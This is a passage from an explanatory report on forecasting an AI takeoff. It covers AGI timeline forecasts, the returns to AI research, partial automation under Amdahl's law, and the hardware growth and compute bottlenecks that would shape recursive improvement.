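This method has a clearer target than the time horizon, but its starting point is poorly known. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An internal Anthropic survey found an average of 4. The same calculation gives 33 months from a starting uplift of 1.2 and 13 months from 4. The full model usually gives somewhat earlier dates than this calculation, because the excess grows faster as AI takes over more of the coding. The group found it somewhat encouraging that all three ways of setting the threshold gave similar dates, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same people chose the inputs for all three.

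The newest forecast, published on 10 November, gives much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50 per cent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

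Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

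Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, and the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in those was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the speed-up tends to grow more slowly in futures that match both figures. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

This is a large revision in under three months, and it depends heavily on evidence from one company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that extra computing for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. If so, AI's own contribution is smaller and the date should be later. Tadepalli also objects that faster AI research is weak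 evidence that AI will soon master other fields, where it may have to wait for new data. AGI as defined here covers only AI research, so this objection matters less for the AGI date than for the time from AGI to superintelligence.

### What forecasters expect

In November 2026, others also moved their forecasts earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he says he changed his mind because of AI's progress in fields with checkable answers and what that implies for AI research. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers something similar quite possible, according to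 Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects AGI to arrive later. Erdil and Kokotajlo debated each other in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) and agreed on more than Patel, the host, had expected.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces all human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
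| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | Over 50 per cent before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20 per cent before 2029 |
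| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Some of the spread arises because the forecasts are for different milestones. Erdil's 2040 is for full automation, so it should not be used unadjusted in a model that starts when AI can do AI research. The wording of a question can matter even more than the choice of expert. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that AI Futures cites, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

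Forecasting track records give some reason to choose an earlier AGI date. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. But these forecasts covered benchmarks and revenue over only 18 months, so they don't test anyone's ability to predict when AGI will arrive.

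### Turning a forecast into a distribution

The third method uses the forecaster's uncertainty as well as the median date. It needs only three dates, by which the forecaster gives AGI a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of arriving. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update quoted such dates from Kokotajlo's coding-uplift forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher. They were April 2027, November 2028 and September 2036, or 8, 27 and 121 months after the forecast.

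An ordinary bell curve fits these badly. If it has a median of 27 months and reaches 90 per cent at 121, it puts more than a third of its probability before the day of the forecast. The waiting time can't be negative and has a long late tail, so it is better to draw a multiplier:

months until AGI = 27 × e^(σz)

Here z is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 10 and 90 per cent points lie 1.28 standard deviations from the middle, so σ must be ln(27/8)/1.28, or 0.95, to match the early date and ln(121/27)/1.28, or 1.17, to match the late date. The program uses 0.95 when z is negative and 1.17 when it is positive, which reproduces all three dates. Draws of z = −1 and z = 1 give about 10 and 87 months.

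The average wait under this distribution is about 54 months, twice the median, because a few draws put AGI very late. The median and range therefore describe the distribution better. As time passes without AGI, the program should discard draws whose AGI date has already passed. By early December 2026, this removes about 2 per cent of them.

To combine forecasters, the program should choose one at random in each run, weighted by how much the user trusts each, and draw a date from that person's distribution. Averaging their dates can give a year that every forecaster considers unlikely, such as 2034 when two equally trusted forecasts are centred on 2028 and 2040.

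For each sampled AGI date, the simulation also needs to use the compute that would exist then. If compute doubles every year, AGI in 2036 starts with 512 times as much as AGI in 2027. If the simulation gives both the same amount, changing the AGI date only shifts the same takeoff curve earlier or later.

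## Setting the strength of recursive improvement

The AGI date determines when AI takes over the research. What happens next depends on the exponent m in the growth equation. The earlier examples assumed values for m, but a 1995 model of research by the economist Charles Jones breaks it down into two quantities that people have tried to measure.

### Deriving the exponent

Jones wanted to explain economic growth, but the same equation works for AI software:

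dS/dt = a × L^λ × S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and a is a constant that sets the pace. The parallel-work exponent, λ, determines how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes", and it is why they normally take λ to be 1 or less.

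The difficulty exponent, β, determines how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by S gives the proportional growth rate, a × L^λ × S^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of S therefore takes 2^β times as long as the last, or 41 per cent longer when β is 0.5. In Jones's model, the economy avoids this slowdown only because a growing population supplies more researchers.

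AI can supply more researchers much faster. Once it does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to S, and the equation becomes

dS/dt = constant × S^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation with m = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling now takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5. When software efficiency doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 1.62 (2^0.7), but the harder problems divide it by 1.41 (2^0.5). Progress is then 1.15 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last one.

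The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, or r. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this definition from a 2020 study of research productivity by Nicholas Bloom and others. Progress speeds up after full automation if r is above 1.

If software efficiency has grown at a steady rate while research effort grew, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort, which makes it easier to estimate. For example, if effort doubled every year and software efficiency doubled 1.4 times a year, r is 1.4. After full automation, those 1.4 doublings of software efficiency would supply 1.4 doublings of AI labour. Only one doubling would be needed to keep progress steady, so progress would accelerate.

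Ord uses the letter r for the exponent m instead, which is 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the returns to research are 1.4 but Ord's r is 1.2. Someone who enters 1.4 as the exponent will calculate that each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, instead of the correct 87 per cent. The mistake is hard to notice because the two quantities are equal when β is 1 and nearly equal in the best-known calculation, where β is 1.01.

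### Estimates of the returns to research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three fields of AI. They measured research effort by the number of papers published each year, which they took from the database OpenAlex. (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of different authors.) For software efficiency they used existing estimates of the average yearly gain. Their central estimates of r lie between about 1.2 and 1.9, with these 90 per cent intervals:

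- Computer vision: 0.73 to 2.09
- Reinforcement learning: 0.38 to 2.71
- Language models: 1.07 to 3.21

Two of the three intervals include values below 1, at which progress would slow down after full automation.

Counting papers misses a lot of relevant work. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research that is not counted as language research. Paper counts also provide little information about staff who train models but never publish.

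Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because that was roughly its share of research spending, so the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which gives an r of 0.96. This estimate leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r.

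Tadepalli compares these figures with other published estimates, including a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and others. The last column below shows how the length of successive doublings would change at each central value if λ were 1. The ranges use different confidence levels.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central r | Range | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and others | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 115% |
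| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | – | 103% |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 96% |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 89% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 87% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 72% |

The lowest estimate comes from computer chess, which has the best data. Chess programs have had ratings for decades, which give a full history of their progress, whereas Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each of their fields. But chess programs are very different from language models, so the better data may not help much.

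Tadepalli's estimate has the advantage of relying mainly on the cost of running AI, while most others use the cost of training it. It draws mainly on a study of prices, which found that software improvements made a fixed level of performance about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year. That figure alone would give an r of about 1.36, but Tadepalli combined it with three estimates based on training, which lowered the result to 1.07.

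The whole set of estimates may also be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew rapidly throughout the period. Some software improvements, including the transformer, the design behind current language models, help much more at large scale. If growth in compute made those gains possible, r would be lower once compute stopped growing. But most estimates leave out gains from post-training and better tools, which would raise r if counted.

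All these estimates of acceleration also assume that AI researchers can get enough compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback dies out if labour and compute are strong complements. Ho and Whitfill calculate that even a milder dependence on compute would put all their estimates below 1.

The evidence is consistent with either acceleration or a slowdown. A simple model could use 1.2 as its central value and also run with 0.8 and 1.9.

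### Checking the 17-month calculation

Chan and colleagues' 17-month example uses Ho and Whitfill's figures, which average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 across the three fields. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last (2^−0.39 ≈ 0.76).

For progress to become ten times as fast, software efficiency has to double about 8.5 times (log₂10 / 0.39). Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total is

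4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year of progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks.

The arithmetic is right, but a λ of 1.40 is strange. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, so extra researchers would make each other more productive, which is the opposite of stepping on toes. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, but hope that their ratio is reasonably reliable.

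This problem comes from having only average growth rates. When effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, any pair of λ and β with the right ratio fits equally well. For example, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 fit as well as λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505. But the speed of acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, and halving both halves the difference.

The effect is easy to calculate. Under the doubling rule, the time until progress is ten times as fast is

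0.9 × first doubling time / (1 − 2^(β−λ))

The table keeps r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and changes only λ and the β that goes with it.

| λ | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings until progress is 10 times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 11.8 | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 87% | 16.9 | 32 months |
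| 0.50 | 0.36 | 91% | 23.7 | 44 months |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 94% | 39.5 | 71 months |

With λ at 1, the highest value economists normally allow, the wait rises from 17 months to 23. With λ at 0.3, it rises to about six years. That case also requires almost 40 doublings, a nearly trillionfold gain, and software may well reach its ceiling first.

An r above 1 is therefore not enough for a fast takeoff. With λ at 1 and r at 1.07 (Tadepalli's central value), progress accelerates but takes more than seven and a half years to become ten times as fast.

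Starting the calculation at today's pace also makes the 17-month figure too long. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. An initial speed-up from that workforce would shorten every doubling, including the first.

A program should therefore take r and λ as separate inputs and calculate β as λ/r. The history of AI gives some guidance on r but very little on λ, so it makes sense to try several values of λ up to 1.

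### When AI does only part of the research

The doubling rule assumes that AI does every research task. Until it can, the tasks that people still do will limit the pace. Suppose a project takes a team 100 days, and AI can do a share f of the work in no time at all. The people still need 100 × (1 − f) days for the rest, so the largest possible speed-up is

1 / (1 − f)

This is a case of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI research. The last column of the table assumes that AI does its share of the work in a tenth of the time people would take.

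| Share automated (f) | Speed-up if AI's share takes no time | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.2 |

With very fast AI, automating the first half of the work only doubles the pace, while going from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies it by ten. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that companies will have more and more reason to automate the last human tasks. Anthropic reports that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, they would finish in a fifth of the time.

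It is easy to overestimate f, which is a share of all the work, measured by how long people would need to do it. By November 2026 AI was writing over 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. But if writing code used to take 30 per cent of researchers' time, automating all of it would speed up research by at most a factor of 1.4.

Claude led 26 per cent of research and development work in August 2026, a measure closer to what the formula needs. With this share, the formula gives a speed-up of at most 1.35. The true speed-up could be higher, because AI also helps with work that people lead. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic estimates that AI does at least large chunks of the task, under close human direction, in over 90 per cent of the company's research and development work.

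Amdahl's law is a strict assumption, because no amount of extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. Tadepalli relaxes it with a number σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Research output with unlimited AI labour is then at most

human labour / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0, this is the same as Amdahl's law. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, automating half the tasks could raise output almost sixfold, and automating 90 per cent could raise it more than 360-fold. The result depends heavily on σ, but the evidence for its value is thin. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from Epoch AI's GATE model and uses a range from 0 to 0.83.

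Because AI labour is limited, Tadepalli's model has a second limit, which caps total research output at the combined labour of people and AI. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. If an AI workday were worth as much as a human one, research output could be at most 6.7 times what the people would produce alone, even if AI could do 99 per cent of the tasks. Automating more tasks would only divide the same AI labour among more of them.

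The feedback loop therefore needs AI to become cheaper to run, so that there is more AI labour, and to take over the remaining human tasks. If f stays at 0.9 and σ is 0, better software can bring the speed-up close to ten but never beyond it. Once the speed-up is near that limit, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find while research effort stays about the same.

Tadepalli calculates one return for making AI cheaper and another for automating more tasks. Acceleration can be self-sustaining only if both are above 1. The return for cheaper AI is the 1.07 in the table of estimates. The return for automating more tasks is 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This second return depends on METR's time horizon. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. Starting with no automation, f would rise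 to 0.6 after one doubling, 0.84 after two and 0.94 after three.

On these figures, automation would spread fast enough, and the cost of AI would be the likelier obstacle. But the return for automating more tasks could easily be much lower than 3.45. That figure assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon, including tasks whose results are hard to check. It also assumes that horizons grow as fast in real research as on METR's tasks, but the internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest that they grow more slowly.

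### Measuring the loop before full automation

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback as it is now, while people still do much of the research. They follow an improvement once round the loop, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

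- the return to research, which is how much software efficiency rises with research effort;
- how much research effort rises with AI capability;
- how much AI capability rises with software efficiency.

When AI does all the research and its labour is proportional to software efficiency, the second and third factors multiply to 1. That leaves only the return to research, so the condition is again that r is above 1.

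Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1 and the third elasticity at 6.5, so the second elasticity must be larger than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

At the threshold of 15 per cent per index point, the 4.5 points that a doubling of software efficiency adds to the index are just enough to double research effort, so each doubling provides the extra effort needed for the next. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

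To estimate the effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and is 16 points lower. Studies from that time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold. The true figure is probably even lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because making engineers faster does not speed up all of research by the same amount.

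The threshold is as uncertain as the 9 per cent. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. The threshold rises if research effort is growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may have grown much faster recently than in the older figures.

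Another method suggests a weaker loop. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. This factor measures how much a smarter AI is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Even with a factor of 0.3, the loop reaches the 15 per cent threshold only if companies spend about half their research budgets on running AI researchers. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and the factor comes partly from a study published in 2023.

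### Signs that the feedback is getting stronger

An average over 16 points can hide a large recent increase. If all of the fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that the effect of each point is probably rising, and note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of how well Claude models and human researchers decide what to do next in AI research. Claude models from 2025 made better decisions than the researchers about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

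Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) have since measured one part of research skill more directly in *TasteVal*. They gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model or expert chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same AI coder did the programming for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

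The score is a compute multiplier, so a model that needs half as much compute as the best expert to reach the same result scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compare the multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The multiplier used to double with every 15.7-point rise in the index and now doubles with every 4.6-point rise. The recent rate is about 16 per cent per point, almost exactly what Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires.

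But the two percentages measure different things. Better choices of experiment make experimental compute more productive, and compute is only one input to research. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds, so getting 16 per cent more from each unit of it raises research effort by about 10 per cent. The multiplier also overstates the gain if companies still let people choose most of the experiments.

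When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the quality of the final solutions, ignoring how much computing they took, the models' scores relative to the experts had doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. AI seems to have become much quicker at reaching a good answer, while the best answer it can reach has kept improving at the same rate as before.

The choice between these measures could change a forecast a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into the AI Futures Model, the chance that improvements in research taste alone would sustain an acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it assumes that the trend continues and that the eight problems are typical of research at the leading companies.

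METR's assessment of Anthropic found progress at about twice the historical rate. This is evidence about the company's research as a whole, but it doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining. A single improvement in AI tools could double the pace without raising it further, so a modeller would need to know how the speed-up changes as AI continues to improve.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The problems in TasteVal have easily checked results, and METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks. Cunningham and colleagues call the abilities that help AI improve AI software "narrow" capabilities, and those that matter for the wider economy "broad" ones. In their model, only the narrow capabilities feed back into research. AI could therefore keep getting better at making AI software more efficient while its ability to run a business or choose a medical treatment improved much more slowly.

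They admit that the division is too sharp. An acceleration in narrow capabilities would probably also cover much of mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check, and some of the discoveries might help elsewhere. An AI trying to improve its benchmark scores, for instance, might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would be useful in almost every field.

This matters because superintelligence is defined as covering almost all intellectual work. Placing it a fixed number of doublings of software efficiency past AGI means assuming that broad capabilities keep up. If each doubling adds less to them than the last, S can rise quickly while superintelligence remains far away.

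The narrow acceleration could also be brief. Suppose running an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the computing it needs to nothing, total efficiency only doubles, because the other process still needs as much as before. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can never run more than twice as fast on that chip.

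Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. For a while, the product of the three elasticities could exceed 1, and progress would accelerate. The acceleration would end once the easy process had little room left for improvement, unless AI had learned to improve the other process by then. A constant r cannot produce this pattern, so a modeller who considers it likely should let r fall as software efficiency rises.

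## Adding hardware growth and compute limits

The doubling rule assumes that AI researchers improve software while the stock of chips stays the same. But companies keep adding chips, which shortens a takeoff. They may also run short of chips for testing ideas, which would lengthen it. A model can show both effects only if it treats the different uses of chips separately.

### Three jobs for the same chips

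Cunningham and colleagues divide an AI company's research computing into three parts:

- Training compute (T) makes the next AI more capable. It enters the model through effective compute, S × T.
- Inference compute (K) runs finished AI models, including the AI researchers.
- Experimental compute (E) tests new ideas, mostly through trial training runs.

Whitfill and Wu's equations in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* show where the last two belong. If a company has H human researchers and one AI researcher needs c units of compute at today's efficiency, its research labour is

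L = H + S × K / c

and software improves at the rate

dS/dt = a × F(E, L)^λ × S^(1−β)

This is Jones's equation with labour replaced by F(E, L), a combination of experiments and labour. Training compute doesn't appear in it, so although more training makes the AI more capable, it speeds up research only if the modeller also assumes that more capable AI does better research.

The jobs also differ in timing. A new chip can run AI researchers as soon as it is working, but using it for training raises capability only when the next training run finishes.

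Little is publicly known about how companies divide their chips between uses. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research compute for final training runs and 90 per cent for experiments. They found no data on the share used to run AIs as researchers, though that share is probably rising fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about once a month.

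A simple model can keep the shares constant and use one quantity, C, for all three jobs. If C doubles while S stays the same, AI labour and experiments both double, and research goes 2^λ times as fast.

Some published models include only one use of compute. In Tadepalli's model, "compute" means inference compute, and its physical stock is fixed. He warns that the model does not cover shortages of training or experimental compute, so his 49 per cent chance of acceleration assumes that neither shortage stops it.

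### How fast hardware is growing

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

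The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in one year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times (Jason Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, 2026). The gap arises because calculating speed often isn't what limits a running model. A chip generating a model's output spends most of its time moving data out of memory (Epoch AI, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026), and newer chips have improved at this faster than at arithmetic.

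The table compares these figures with other Epoch AI estimates, including the growth of frontier training runs and of installed capacity.

| What is growing | Times a year | Months to double | Best use in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 | Future additions to the world's stock |
| Installed AI computing power, since 2022 | 3.3 | 7 | The world's stock up to now |
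| Capacity to run agents, latest year | 4.6 | 5.5 | Number of AI researchers (K) |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | 4 | 6 | One leading company's experiments (E) |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 5 | Effective compute (T) |

The growth figure for agents should not stay at 4.6 for long. Once memory is no longer the limit, computing speed becomes the limit, and whichever grows more slowly sets the long-run pace. A modeller could reduce the growth in K from 4.6 to about 2.5 over a few years.

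Hardware is also easy to count twice. The price of running a model falls partly because chips improve, so someone who sets the growth of S from that falling price and then multiplies by 4.6 for hardware has included the better chips in both numbers.

### Encoding a slowdown

The leading AI companies' compute has been growing faster than the world's total, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they reach about 80 per cent within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the world does. A simulation can include this limit by giving the company its own growth rate until it reaches a chosen share of the total,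 then switching to the world's rate.

The world's rate depends on money, chips and power, so the compute added each year is the smallest of three amounts:

- spending × compute per dollar
- the chip industry's maximum output
- new electrical power × compute per watt

Money may run short first. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world economy. Its *AI data centers* projected in June that capital spending by five of the largest builders would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once a leading company can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips, quadrupling its compute every year would require total spending to more than double annually.

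Compute keeps growing even after spending stops growing. Chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so a constant budget buys more compute every year, all of which adds to the existing stock. Suppose sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and spending then goes flat. If no chips wear out, the stock still doubles in the first year, then grows 1.7-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. A model that sets compute growth to zero when spending goes flat therefore slows down much too sharply.

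Chip output currently depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use projected shipments of this memory to estimate how much hardware the industry can build through 2027. They conclude that two years' production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Most of these agents would presumably serve customers, leaving only a fraction for AI research.

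OpenAI's growth gives a rough idea of how much a power limit would slow compute growth. Its electrical capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute roughly quadrupled each year, so compute per watt rose by about a third a year. With no new power, its compute could grow at about that rate, but only if OpenAI replaced its old chips fast enough.

A modeller who doesn't want to track three limits can use a growth rate that falls smoothly:

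d(t) = d_end + (d_start − d_end) × e^(−t/τ)

Here d is compute doublings per year, t is years from now and τ controls how quickly growth slows. If d starts at 1.3 and falls towards 0.4, with τ at three years, compute grows 18-fold in five years, compared with 90-fold without the slowdown. The slowdown matters a lot for a takeoff that starts in 2031 but very little for one that starts next year.

### A hundred times more researchers, no more chips

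The function F(E, L) determines how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while experimental compute stays fixed. The extra researchers could design better experiments, discard bad ideas sooner and learn more from small tests, but at some point they may have nothing to do but wait for results.

Economists usually describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

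F = (γ × E^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the importance of compute, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, E^γ × L^(1−γ). The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, where a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

The table gives both inputs equal weight and sets them to 1 at the start, so research effort also starts at 1.

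| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | Limit as labour grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 | none |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The Cobb-Douglas figure is the square root of 100, or 10. At σ = 0.5 it is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98, and even infinite labour could only double research effort. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI estimate, the figures fall to 4.6 for Cobb-Douglas and 1.5 for σ = 0.5.

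Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for a software explosion with fixed compute in each case. With the letters used here, it is:

- λ > β if σ is above 1
- λ × (1 − γ) > β if σ is exactly 1
- β < 0 if σ is below 1

The first condition is the familiar requirement that the returns to research (r) exceed 1. The second is much harder to meet: r has to exceed 2 with equal weights, and 3 with a two-thirds weight on compute, while Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate of r is 1.89. The third condition would mean that software gets easier to improve as it gets better, so that even a constant human workforce would set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

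These conditions describe long-run behaviour, and a takeoff may be over before then. At σ = 0.9, a software explosion is impossible in the strict sense, but research effort could still rise several hundredfold before reaching its limit. Over the first hundredfold increase in labour, the σ = 0.9 case is hard to tell apart from Cobb-Douglas.

When labour and compute are strong complements and AI labour is abundant, research effort rises in proportion to experimental compute, E. Software growth then settles at r times the growth of E, with both measured in doublings a year. If r is 1.2 and E grows 2.5-fold a year, software efficiency grows about threefold a year. That is close to the older estimates of its historical pace, so in this case an enormous AI workforce would eventually do little more than keep progress at its usual speed.

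### One data set, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data are 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips. They estimated a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that compute per employee rises sixfold when wages double relative to the price of compute.

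The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. A useful test of a new method may have to be close in size to the largest current models, and those keep growing. The number of such tests a company can run is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. Although each calculation got cheaper, the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without more experiments.

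The first version uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the analysis completely changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

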